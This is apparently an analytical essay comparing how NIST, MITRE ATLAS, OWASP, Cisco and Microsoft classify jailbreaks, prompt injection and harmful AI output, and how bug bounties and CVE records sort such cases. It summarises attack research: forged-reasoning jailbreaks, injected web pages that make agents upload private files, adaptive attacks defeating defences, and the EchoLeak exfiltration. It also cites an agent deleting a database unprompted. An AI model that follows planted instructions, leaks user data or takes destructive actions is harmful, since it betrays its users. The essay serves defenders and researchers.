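OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, classifies jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines injection as manipulating a model's responses through specific inputs to alter its behaviour, which can include bypassing safety measures. This definition doesn't require an application to combine trusted and untrusted text, so almost any jailbreak meets it.

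OWASP still recommends different remedies for the two attacks. According to a Japanese translation of its entry, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, developers can reduce injection through safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, but they must keep updating the model's training and safety mechanisms to prevent jailbreaks. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a similar relationship between the attacks but, unlike OWASP, classifies them as two distinct techniques, each of which can help with the other.

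In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks by who supplies the text. They treat jailbreaking as a form of direct prompting, in which the attacker is the user, and list indirect prompt injection separately because the text comes from a third party. This separates a user's request for help with a weapon from an instruction hidden in third-party text, but it puts jailbreaking in the same category as a customer overriding a shop's system prompt.

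Cisco has classified jailbreaks and prompt injection both together and separately. In December 2025, Chang and colleagues listed Goal Hijacking, which covered prompt injection, and Jailbreak as separate attacker objectives. The entries under the two objectives overlapped considerably. Obfuscation (disguising the wording of an attack) and attacks involving several agents appeared under direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking.

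In September 2026 Cisco merged jailbreaks and prompt injection under Goal Hijacking. It explained that five researchers asked to sort the hardest attacks into injections and jailbreaks would probably give different answers. Requiring detectors to separate categories that overlapped heavily also made the labels worse and detection less reliable. Detectors learn from labelled examples, so if reviewers label half the examples of a certain attack "injection" and half "jailbreak", the detector has to learn a difference that isn't in the text.

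Cisco has relevant experience because it sells AI security products that include such detectors. Its web page for the first version, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, carries the product name Cisco AI Defense. The company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer classes that a detector can recognise, and those may not be the most useful ones for someone investigating an incident.

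Its announcement also gives no figures on how often reviewers disagreed. One common measure of agreement allows for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two reviewers agreed on 80 per cent of attacks and would have agreed on 50 per cent by guessing, κ would be 0.6, which leaves a lot of disagreement. Cisco could publish κ for its old classes. A higher κ for the merged class would prove little by itself, because reviewers would no longer have to tell the old classes apart.

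Reviewers might disagree because they see only the text of an attack, which doesn't show who sent it. The same sentence can be a jailbreak when a user types it and an injection when it arrives in a web page. The application, though, can usually distinguish text the user typed from text in a page it retrieved. Cisco partly accepts this distinction. It puts both attacks under one heading, but it still records the source of the input and the differences in defence in its more detailed techniques, which is most of the information an investigator would need.

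### Evidence of a shared mechanism

Some jailbreaks and injections exploit the same weakness. A model receives a single stream of text, in which markers show the role of each part, such as the user's messages, retrieved pages or the model's own reasoning. A role determines how much authority the text has, so the model should use a retrieved page as information but never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify roles mostly by how text sounds and much less by the markers.

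They tested this with an automatic system that added forged reasoning to harmful requests. The forged text imitated the style of the target model's reasoning and argued for compliance. They tried 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate rose to between 17 and 52 per cent on the three GPT-5 models and above 80 per cent on the other three.

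Ye and colleagues then put the forged reasoning into web pages that an agent had to summarise. An attack succeeded if the agent uploaded a private file to an outside server. Ordinary planted commands succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time, except on one model, where they succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded 56 to 70 per cent of the time. The same technique therefore helped a user get round the developer's restrictions and a stranger make an agent act against its user.

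To test whether style was responsible, they rewrote the forgeries to keep the same argument without sounding like the model's reasoning. Average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The quality of the argument seems to have mattered little, since absurd arguments succeeded 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent. The fall to 10 per cent applies only to forged reasoning, and Ye and colleagues used a different method to study ordinary injections.

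Researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigned to a piece of text. The training examples were identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. When the researchers marked users' messages as tool output, the classifier still gave those messages an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent of being user text, depending on the model.

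They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file. The planted command was always the same, but the text around it varied, and in some versions it included a claim that the command came from the user. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group the classifier rated least like user text, and 70 per cent of the time in the group it rated most like user text.

This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to ordinary injections, though it is less direct than the restyling experiment. A framing that makes a command look more like a user's may also make it more effective for some other reason, although the relationship held when Ye and colleagues accounted for the role each framing declared. They examined the internal activity of only four models, all of moderate size, so larger models may behave differently.

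The study also covers only jailbreaks that imitate a role with more authority, and Ye and colleagues note that jailbreaking is broader than prompt injection. A user can jailbreak a model without imitating anyone, for example by writing a request in a language that the safety training barely covered. Even Willison, who did much to separate the terms, wrote that the research "leads to some very concerning jailbreaks", although its title refers to prompt injection.

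Completely solving role confusion would still leave many jailbreaks possible. If a model always knew where each piece of text came from, it could ignore an instruction hidden in a web page, because a web page has no authority to give orders. But users are allowed to make requests, so if a user asked for help making a weapon, the model would still have to recognise that request as forbidden and refuse it.

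### How defences hold up

The same methods can also find both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reportedly let almost no attacks through in their original tests. Those tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated methods not designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that proposed an attack, scored the result and tried again. Most of the defences then let through more than 90 per cent of attacks.

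Reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacking model when it succeeds, beat both Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against injections, in every case tested. Another injection defence, MetaSecAlign, had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but 96 per cent when an automated search adapted to it. More than 500 people took part in a competition, and on a selected set of problems they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

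The same search methods beat defences against jailbreaks and defences against prompt injection, which is only weak evidence that the two attacks are one kind. Adaptive attacks have also beaten defences for image classifiers, as Nasr and colleagues point out, and nobody calls those attacks jailbreaks. Their study also can't show whether one defence could work against both, because they tested each defence separately, mostly on the problem it was designed for, and only two of the 12 were mainly for jailbreaks. They warn that the results for different defences are not comparable, because they had to use different tests.

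*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence on one narrow problem, stopping a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. An automated attacker that learned from its failures made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before the user saw them. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

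This presumably worked because the application's owner knows the secret, so a program can look for it. Weapon instructions have no fixed wording, so a developer who wants to catch them will probably need another model to judge the answer, and attackers may be able to fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors of this general sort on injections. Three let through more than 90 per cent of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

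### What helps against each

A company that can't rely on the model to resist a planted command can still limit what the command could achieve. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* quotes the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

Meta turned a similar idea into a rule in October 2025. Without human supervision, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The email assistant in the hidden-instruction case can do all three. If the company required the user to approve every outgoing message, the hidden instruction might still take over the assistant, but the assistant could not send the email by itself.

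Willison recommends the rule but found a weakness in it. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, but also relabeled combinations of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

None of this does much about the weapon request. A chatbot with no tools and no private data complies with Meta's rule, but it can still display the weapon instructions, and that text is dangerous in itself. The developer has to rely on refusals, filters, the removal of dangerous knowledge, or action against the user's account. Banning the account makes sense for a jailbreaker, who usually controls it, but not after an attack through a hidden instruction, because the account then belongs to the victim.

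Permissions don't divide the two attacks perfectly, however. They also help against a customer who tries to talk a shop's agent into running a database command it has no permission to run. And some injections do their harm through text. Willison describes a planted instruction that makes an assistant show the user a false error message, asking them to paste some coded text into another website to recover lost data. That text contains the user's private information. The assistant itself sends nothing, so limits on outgoing messages would not help.

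Companies that buy detectors need to know which attacks the vendor trained them on. Willison warns that a product trained on jailbreaks may block a disguised request for a napalm recipe but allow a planted request to find the latest sales figures and email them to a stranger. The second request contains nothing offensive and would be proper if the user had made it. A vendor that uses a merged class like Cisco's should therefore publish separate detection rates for text that users type and text that the application retrieves. A single average could be high even if the detector missed nearly every command planted in a web page.

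## How published taxonomies divide the field

Whether a taxonomy needs one class or two for jailbreaks and prompt injections depends partly on how its designers divide the field. NIST divides attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to violate. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, divides them by the attacker's steps. OWASP lists the ten risks it considers most important for a given kind of application. In these three schemes, harmful content appears mostly as the result of an attack. Cisco and Microsoft also set out to cover safety. Cisco added a list of harmful content to a list of attacks, while Microsoft labelled each failure as a safety or security issue.

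### NIST's dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They first divide attacks by type of system, with separate taxonomies for predictive systems, such as image classifiers, and generative systems, such as chatbots. The main classes in each taxonomy are the attacker's goals. Both include the three goals adapted from the triad, and the generative taxonomy adds misuse enablement.

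For generative systems, the analyst then records what the attacker controls, which may be part of the training data, the model itself, or outside resources such as web pages that the model will read. Some attackers control none of these and can only send queries. Attackers' knowledge of the system ranges from complete, in a "white-box" attack, to almost none, in a "black-box" attack.

An analyst could describe the planted backdoor as a training-stage attack on integrity by someone who controls part of the data. Each part of that description helps the developer choose a defence. Since the attacker controls data, the developer can compare each downloaded file with the publisher's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. This check would detect content that a website's new owner had replaced, but not poison that was already there when the publisher made the hash. It would not stop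 the hidden instruction, because that attacker controls a page that the assistant reads long after training.

The same technique can fall under more than one goal. Prompt injection, for instance, appears in the index under all four goals for generative systems, so people who use the scheme should classify events by goal and record the technique separately.

The index is also less tidy than the scheme it summarises. It places supply-chain attacks alongside the four goals, although a supply chain is a route into a system that an attacker might use for any purpose. A poisoned model that leaks its users' data would belong under both "supply chain" and "privacy". The text also describes misuse by retraining a model until it stops refusing and by planting a backdoor that works as a jailbreak, but a tester who planned from the index alone would miss both because it lists only prompt injection under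 misuse.

NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way machine learning works. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures without an adversary, as well as conventional attacks on the platforms that run AI systems, which they assign to older security taxonomies. The taxonomy therefore includes reconstructing much of a model by sending it thousands of queries, but not copying its weights after guessing a server password, although the owner loses something similar in both cases.

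They also do not claim to cover every such attack, and they present their taxonomy as a starting point for agreeing on terms. A single preprint server held more than 11,354 references on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

This scheme has no separate list of harmful content, so a tester would need another source to know which subjects to try. Harmful content falls under misuse enablement when someone gets around a restriction meant to prevent it, and the index has an entry for "misaligned outputs" under integrity.

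### MITRE's steps of an attack

MITRE modelled its ATLAS catalogue on ATT&CK, an earlier catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both consist of tactics, which are an intruder's goals at a given point in an attack, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. One tactic in *ATLAS* (2026) is AI Model Access, which covers attempts to gain some level of access to a model.

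One attack may involve several tactics, since a tactic can be a means to something else. An intruder might gain access to a model, get past its safeguards and then use its tools to copy files. An analyst using ATLAS describes this as a sequence of tactics and doesn't have to choose one class for the whole incident. Overlap between categories therefore matters less in ATLAS than it would in a scheme for counting incidents.

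Jailbreaks are steps in this sense. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* defines one as making a language model ignore or bypass its safety behaviours or guardrails, so that it produces outputs it should withhold. This definition is broader than usual because it includes altering a model's weights, which NIST treats separately as fine-tuning circumvention. Adversaries may use a jailbreak to evade the model's defences and obtain harmful content or confidential information, or to gain privileges, such as the ability to run an agent's tools for their own purposes.

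MITRE places what happens after a jailbreak under a separate entry, *External Harms*. This entry covers adversaries abusing their access to a system to cause harm outside it, whether to the organisation's finances or reputation, its users or the general public. The *Societal Harm* entry gives children's exposure to vulgar content as an example.

ATLAS includes harmful content only as damage that an adversary causes. It covers a chatbot that swears at a child after a stranger tampers with it. If nobody tampered with the chatbot, an analyst would have to invent an adversary to classify the same output. The same is true of the wrong dose.

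MITRE bases its entries on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues object that this leaves out attacks nobody has documented yet. The objection has some merit, but two recent changes weaken it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes updates every month and lets users filter techniques by maturity to tell emerging threats from established ones. A project with 16 companies, including banks, a hospital operator and security firms, also contributed more than 45 techniques and subtechniques, with new coverage of agents.

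Frequent updates to ATLAS make it harder to compare figures over time. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques (about 170 with subtechniques) in the May 2026 release, and advises readers to cite the release along with the numbers. A company that counts its incidents by technique should also cite the release, because if MITRE splits a technique in two, the company's figure for the old one could halve without any change in what attackers do.

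### OWASP's lists of ten

OWASP publishes one list of ten risks for applications built on language models and another for agentic applications. Chang and colleagues mention prompt injection, insecure output handling and disclosure of sensitive information from the first list, and goal hijacking, tool misuse and poisoning of an agent's memory from the second.

These entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, insecure output handling is a developer's mistake, such as passing a model's output to another program without checking it, and disclosure is a result. The hidden instruction could involve all three if it makes the assistant write a command that the mail program carries out unchecked, and the user's letters then reach a stranger. As a classification, the list has the faults that Howard and Longstaff found in lists of attack terms.

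The main purpose of OWASP's lists is to set priorities, and a short list with overlaps can work well for that. A small company about to launch a chatbot can read ten entries in an afternoon. Chang and colleagues complain that ten entries leave out a lot, which is to be expected of such a short list, but they acknowledge that the lists turn scattered research into categories that teams can test.

OWASP's lists are also less strictly about attackers than the NIST and MITRE schemes. The 2025 edition for language models includes misinformation, which covers the wrong dose, and excessive agency, which covers the deleted database. Either can occur without an attack. Other harmful content, such as a slur or weapon instructions, has no entry of its own and is covered mainly under prompt injection, which in OWASP's usage includes jailbreaks.

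### Cisco's two catalogues

Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* goes much further in bringing safety into the scheme. It calls AI security and AI safety "inseparable", arguing that a security attack often ends in a safety failure such as harmful content. Many attacks do end this way, but some safety failures, such as a model giving the wrong drug dose, happen without an attack.

Before 2025, Robust Intelligence described its *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* as the first AI threat taxonomy to combine security and safety risks. Cisco's web page for its framework closely follows the wording of Robust Intelligence's page in places, so the two look like one line of work rather than independent efforts.

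The definitions changed. Robust Intelligence described safety as preventing harm from the unintended consequences of an application, and security as protecting data and computing resources from unauthorised access or attack. Chang and colleagues define safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values, and they include protection from "unauthorized use" in their definition of security. Under these newer definitions, answering the weapon request is a failure of both safety and security, because the answer was unethical and the user had no permission to obtain the instructions.

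In the technical part of Cisco's 2025 taxonomy, objectives are meant to give the reason for an attack, techniques the method, and subtechniques the variations on that method. For example, one subtechnique under the masquerading objective is to pose as a trusted agent or tool. An attacker might register a malicious tool under the name of a company's real database tool, so that agents send their queries to the attacker.

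The other part lists 25 types of harmful content in five groups. Sixteen, including hate speech, self-harm and weapons, come under safety harms and toxicity. The rest concern cybersecurity, integrity, intellectual property and privacy. Chang and colleagues compiled the list from published research, datasets, standards and existing filters, and kept the types that did the worst harm and had the most distinctive content. These criteria are sensible for building a filter, but they don't take an attacker's reasons into account.

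An appendix to the report places all 25 content types in the hierarchy, under an objective called "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", so the two parts are less separate than they first appear. The total of 112 subtechniques includes these 25, and the other 87 describe ways of attacking a system. Cisco could therefore reply that everything is in one hierarchy.

Although the taxonomy numbers the content types as subtechniques, it is still two catalogues, each organized on a different principle. A subtechnique is supposed to be a variation on an attacker's method, and profanity is not a method. The list also includes hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and these usually happen without any attacker. Chang and colleagues themselves write that harmful outputs are not necessarily the result of attacks.

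Even without the content types, the objectives don't follow a single principle. "Data Privacy Violations" describes what an attacker wants, "Supply Chain Compromise" describes a way in, and "Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks" concerns the media a system handles. "Jailbreak" is both an objective and the only technique listed under it. Detection evasion appears under supply-chain compromise, although Chang and colleagues say it helps with nearly every other objective.

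Some labels are also inconsistent. In the body of Cisco's report, objective 5 is "System Manipulation", but in the appendix it is "Persistence", which concerns attacks that remain in an agent's memory or settings. Technique 1.3 also has different names in the two places. These look like editing mistakes that Cisco can easily correct. But Cisco wants organisations to use its scheme when they exchange incident reports, and two companies could use the same number to mean different things.

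The best argument for having both catalogues is that testers can combine them. Chang and colleagues recommend testing whether various jailbreak methods can produce each type of content. With five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 content types, a tester has 125 combinations to try. A tester with only the list of methods might try them all on a single content type, and one with only the list of content types might make 25 plain requests. The lists work well together because they describe different aspects of the same event, and they don't need to belong to one hierarchy to do so.

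### Two meanings of "integrity"

Chang and colleagues use "integrity" in both catalogues, with different meanings. In the technical hierarchy it has roughly its traditional security meaning, and losing it means someone has tampered with a system. In the other, the objective "Sabotage / Integrity Degradation" covers attacks that corrupt a model's reasoning, its memory or the data it draws on.

In the content list, "Integrity Compromise" covers four types of content: hallucinations or misinformation, and unauthorised financial, legal and medical advice. Chang and colleagues explain that the group concerns misinformation, professional boundaries and trust in institutions. A chatbot can give this kind of advice without any tampering.

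The wrong dose therefore counts as an integrity compromise, even if no one has tampered with the model, its data or its code. Most security engineers would call the planted backdoor a breach of integrity, but neither of its likely headings contains the word. Cisco's taxonomy puts poisoned training data under "Feedback Loop Manipulation" and backdoors under "Supply Chain Compromise". A hospital that filed its incidents under these headings and then searched for "integrity" would find the dosing error and miss the backdoor.

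The content group also mixes false output, such as hallucinations, with unauthorised output, such as medical advice from a system that nobody approved to give it. Unauthorised advice may still be correct. A chatbot answer that gives the wrong dose may be both false and unauthorised, so one reviewer could record it as misinformation and another as unauthorised advice. Reviewers would also have to separate misinformation from disinformation, which appears under safety harms. The usual difference is whether someone means to deceive, which a reviewer often can't tell from the text.

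Cisco could remove much of this confusion by renaming the group "false or unqualified advice" and keeping "integrity" for tampering.

### Cisco's ratings of other schemes

Chang and colleagues compare their framework, Cisco's, with the others on seven features in a table: content safety, AI security, lifecycle scope, agents and tools, multiple media, supply chains and unified integration. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" for all seven. Of the 28 ratings for MITRE, NIST, OWASP and a group of AI companies' own guidelines, three are "Yes", 17 are "Partial" and eight are "No".

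In this table, Cisco, a vendor, rates its own scheme against its rivals'. Four of the features match four of Cisco's five design principles: integrating threats with harmful content, covering the whole lifecycle, allowing for agents and handling several media. Cisco's scheme was therefore bound to do well. It would probably have scored much lower if the features had been clear definitions, agreement among reviewers and classes that don't overlap.

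Some of the ratings also look harsh. OWASP gets "No" for content safety, but the appendix describes its coverage as "limited", which sounds more like "Partial". MITRE gets "No" for the same feature, although its entry on societal harm partly covers vulgar content. Its "No" for agents and tools may have been fair in December 2025, but MITRE has expanded its coverage of agents since then.

Cisco says it helped develop the NIST, MITRE and OWASP standards, so its staff presumably know them well, but it also has a product to sell. A buyer could use the seven features as a checklist but should fill in the answers independently. For example, the 2025 edition has a "Yes" for agents, but it was only in 2026 that Cisco added a clear place for an agent that wipes a database on its own.

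### Microsoft's two labels

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy covers failures in agentic systems, whether or not an attacker caused them. It classifies each failure as safety or security, and as new or existing. Security failures involve a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society. New failures are specific to agents, and existing ones already affected other AI systems but may do more damage when a model can act.

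These labels cover cases with no attacker. A hallucinated dose is an existing kind of safety failure. The deleted database is a security failure even though nobody attacked, because the company lost data it needed. Security teams already treat lost data in much the same way, and this classification avoids having to decide whether the agent had a motive.

But separating safety from security leaves the old dispute unresolved. When the email assistant follows a hidden instruction, the system loses confidentiality and the user suffers harm, so the event fits both labels. A successful jailbreak of an agent is a security failure only if the agent's safeguard counts as part of its integrity. People who disagreed about that before reading the taxonomy will probably still disagree about how to label the case.

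The other label is useful mainly for planning. A company that already protects a chatbot and now wants to give it tools can look at the new failures to see what else to test. An investigator looking into an incident has little need to know whether older systems could have failed in the same way.

### The test cases in the main schemes

The six cases show how much a company's records would depend on the scheme it chose. The placements below follow each scheme's definitions, though some are debatable.

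| Case | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | Cisco, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Outside | Outside | Misinformation or unauthorised medical advice |
| Weapon request | Misuse enablement, and arguably integrity | Jailbreak, then harm to society | Jailbreak, and weapons content |
| Hidden instruction | Privacy, through indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, then harm to the user | Goal hijacking, and data privacy violations |
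| Planted backdoor | Integrity, or another goal if the trigger serves one | Poisoning of training data | Feedback loop manipulation or supply-chain compromise |
| Provoked slur | Misuse enablement, if a restriction forbade it | Jailbreak, then harm to reputation, if the user is an adversary | Jailbreak, and hate speech, harassment or profanity |
| Deleted database | Outside | Outside | No clear place |

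Cisco's scheme covers the wrong dose, which the other two leave out. But most cases fit at least two of its headings, and it doesn't always specify whether to use one or both. For the weapon request, both headings are informative because one describes the method and the other the result. For the planted backdoor, the headings are alternatives, and two analysts could reasonably choose different ones.

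### How the schemes score

Howard and Longstaff's six criteria provide a fairer comparison than Cisco's seven features because none of these organisations chose the criteria. The scores are still judgements, and those for repeatability are the least certain, because testing it properly would require several people to classify the same incidents independently.

| Criterion | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP | Cisco, 2025 edition | Microsoft |
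|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | Partly | No, since one attack has several steps | No | No | Partly |
| Exhaustive | No, even for attacks | No | No, only ten entries | Broad, with gaps for agents | Only for agents, if at all |
| Unambiguous | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Repeatable | Fair, if the goal is known | Probably good for observed techniques | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful where safety meets security |
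| Logical and intuitive | Yes | Yes, especially for users of ATT&CK | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Useful for | Choosing defences | Tracing an attack | Setting priorities | Planning tests | Preparing to deploy agents |
| Sense of "one taxonomy" | One principle, for attacks only | One principle, for attacks only | One document | One document | One set of labels, for agents only |

NIST and MITRE are the clearest, partly because they cover less. They include only attacks, so questions about the attacker apply to every entry and give the classes something in common. Cisco covers more of the six cases, but no single question applies to all the cases it covers. A hospital might still prefer a less tidy list that includes the wrong dose.

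Microsoft's taxonomy comes closer than Cisco's to a common principle, because it applies the same labels to every failure, whether or not an attacker is involved. But it covers only AI agents, and it mainly divides failures into safety and security, a distinction people already dispute.

None of the five schemes supports the strongest claim, that harmful outputs, jailbreaks and integrity attacks are one kind of problem that the same people can handle with the same methods. Cisco comes closest when it calls safety and security inseparable, but Chang and colleagues recommend different defences for different problems. They suggest filtering outputs to control harmful content, isolating agents to limit the damage from misused tools, and checking the origin of models and data to catch tampering in the supply chain. A company can buy all of these in one product, but the output filter won't check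 a model file for tampering before someone installs it.

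## How bug bounties, vulnerability records and laws sort the cases

A company that runs a bug bounty has to sort problems more precisely than one that only sells security products, because someone must pay for each report, fix the fault or reject the report. A company can sell an output filter and a check on model files as one product without deciding whether they address the same kind of problem. The people who maintain public vulnerability lists and write laws face decisions similar to those in a bug bounty. Most of them treat the hidden instruction differently from the weapon request, and few have a category that suits the wrong dose.

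### Google's single table

Google first published criteria for AI faults in 2023, as an extension of its abuse bounty. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, someone could change a listing's rating on Google Maps by submitting many fake reviews. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature. Google would not want to stop accepting reviews, so it looks for protections that make large-scale exploitation harder.

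Google's 2023 criteria excluded jailbreaks, along with any other false or forbidden content that people generate in their own sessions. That ruled out both the wrong dose and the weapon request, although the weapon request seems to fit the definition of abuse above, since a user turns a useful feature to a harmful purpose. A prompt injection qualified if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account or property. A planted backdoor qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data, so a trigger that only made the model insult people would not have qualified.

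In the first year of its AI bug bounties, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the rate was similar across all its bounties. AI faults were apparently about as easy to act on as other faults, at least under rules that excluded jailbreaks.

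In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a separate AI programme. It covers faults in which interaction with a generative AI system is essential, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest reward available for either abuse or security, so choosing the wrong label doesn't reduce a researcher's reward. The top category, attacks that change a victim's account or data, earns up to $20,000 in flagship products such as Search and Gemini, or $30,000 with the multipliers that Google applies to some reports. Attacks that leak sensitive data earn at most $15,000 before multipliers.

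Jailbreaks and alignment issues remain outside the programme. Google told researchers that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", SecurityWeek reported. It wants to use the bounty to attract and quickly reward reports of security flaws and abuse. It asks people who find bad content to report it within the product and include the model and the context. Google's reason is procedural, and it does not claim that jailbreaks are harmless.

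Both news reports also list prompt injections among the exclusions, without qualification. Google probably excludes only direct injections that affect the attacker's own session, as it did in 2023, and not the hidden instruction. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay comparing three companies' rules, includes harmful actions caused by prompt injection among the faults Google rewards. It also mentions a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's assistant do something the recipient did not intend.

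### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of the hidden instruction under its safety bounty, which covers cases where a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak private information. OpenAI therefore treats this attack as a safety problem, while Microsoft classes it as a security vulnerability. OpenAI's security bounty takes reports of users gaining access to features or data beyond their permissions.

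To qualify, the injection must work at least half the time. The Effective Altruism Forum essay objects that a much less reliable attack can still do great damage. Suppose that an attacker sends an injection to 100 people and that it has an independent 5 per cent chance of working on each. The chance that it works on at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

so the attacker is almost certain to reach someone. OpenAI's detailed rules do allow for less reliable attacks with serious results, according to the essay, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not a fluke. A threshold saves staff from chasing accidents that they cannot reproduce, but 50 per cent seems high for an attack that costs almost nothing to repeat.

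OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six reports, with a recent average payment of $250, according to the essay. Infosecurity Magazine reported 409 rewarded vulnerabilities in the security programme since April 2023. The gap does not show that OpenAI cares less about safety, because the security programme is much older and, the essay argues, OpenAI's products were most likely already fairly robust. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

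OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from the safety bounty. The essay quotes the company's explanation that cases of disallowed content are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". But OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks in private. In July 2026 it doubled to $50,000 the reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its set of biological safety questions (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants need the company's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement.

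Anthropic divides its reports in a similar way. Its security bounty covers infrastructure and code, while reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and other safety problems go to a separate email address. A private programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) defines as a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers to a wide range of requests. A prompt that gets only a single forbidden answer does not qualify. Researchers have to get past the company's safeguards, called Constitutional Classifiers, and obtain detailed answers to harmful biological questions.

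So none of these programmes pays for the weapon request by itself, but a method that works for many such requests can earn more than Google's highest reward. Companies evidently take some jailbreaks seriously, even though they leave them out of their public bounties. Engineers can study and block a universal method, but they may learn little from a single bad answer. Companies probably also want secrecy, because a public contest to extract biological weapons information would carry obvious risks.

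Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user for permission before running a command, and Anthropic's security policy accepts reports of ways to bypass this permission prompt. The policy does not mention prompt injection by name, but a hidden instruction that bypassed the permission prompt would probably qualify. One that relied on edits the user had approved in advance might not, because Anthropic considers it the user's responsibility if they let the agent edit files without asking and other software then runs an altered file.

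Microsoft covers security flaws and harmful content in one document but handles them differently. It rates the severity of each security flaw. A prompt injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and important if the victim has to click on something. Content problems get no severity rating, and staff decide only whether to investigate them. For weapons content, they look for harmful information that the public cannot readily find elsewhere.

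Researchers normally earn money only for security flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000, but nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Researchers can still report harmful content through the same website by choosing the label "AI derived harm". For critical security flaws, the payment also depends on the method of attack. Manipulating a model's response, the class that includes prompt injection, earns at most $8,000, compared with $30,000 for injecting code.

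Microsoft now covers planted backdoors less explicitly than it once did. Its current list of AI vulnerabilities has no entry for poisoned training data, and in September 2025 it removed the "Model Manipulation" type from its Copilot rewards. A researcher could still report a backdoor, since Microsoft says its list is incomplete, but would have little idea what reward to expect.

| Company | Weapon request | Hidden instruction | Wrong dose |
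|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No reward; report it inside the product | Rewarded if it harms a victim | No reward; report it inside the product |
| OpenAI | Private programme, for universal biological jailbreaks | Safety bounty | Normally no reward |
| Anthropic | Private programme, for universal biological jailbreaks | Probably the security bounty, if it defeats a permission check | No reward from the security bounty |
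| Microsoft | No reward; staff may investigate | Security bounty | Normally no reward |

A wrong medicine dose in an AI system's answer fits poorly under all four companies' rules. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the researcher can suggest a specific remedy, but a parent who notices one bad answer is unlikely to have a remedy to suggest. Microsoft's "Information Integrity" category covers false content only when someone creates it with intent to deceive, so it excludes an unintentional error about medicine. Microsoft also lists inaccurate content from its business assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, among the problems that typically earn no award.

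### Public records of vulnerabilities

Bounties serve the company that pays them. Other organisations rely on public records, above all the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each known flaw a shared identifier. The catalogue now includes prompt injection flaws. In 2025 Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the security company Aim Security had discovered and named EchoLeak.

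EchoLeak closely resembled the hidden-instruction case. An attacker emailed an employee instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with the company's own documents and follow the attacker's instructions. It then put private information in a web address, which the employee's software contacted automatically to load an image, so the employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

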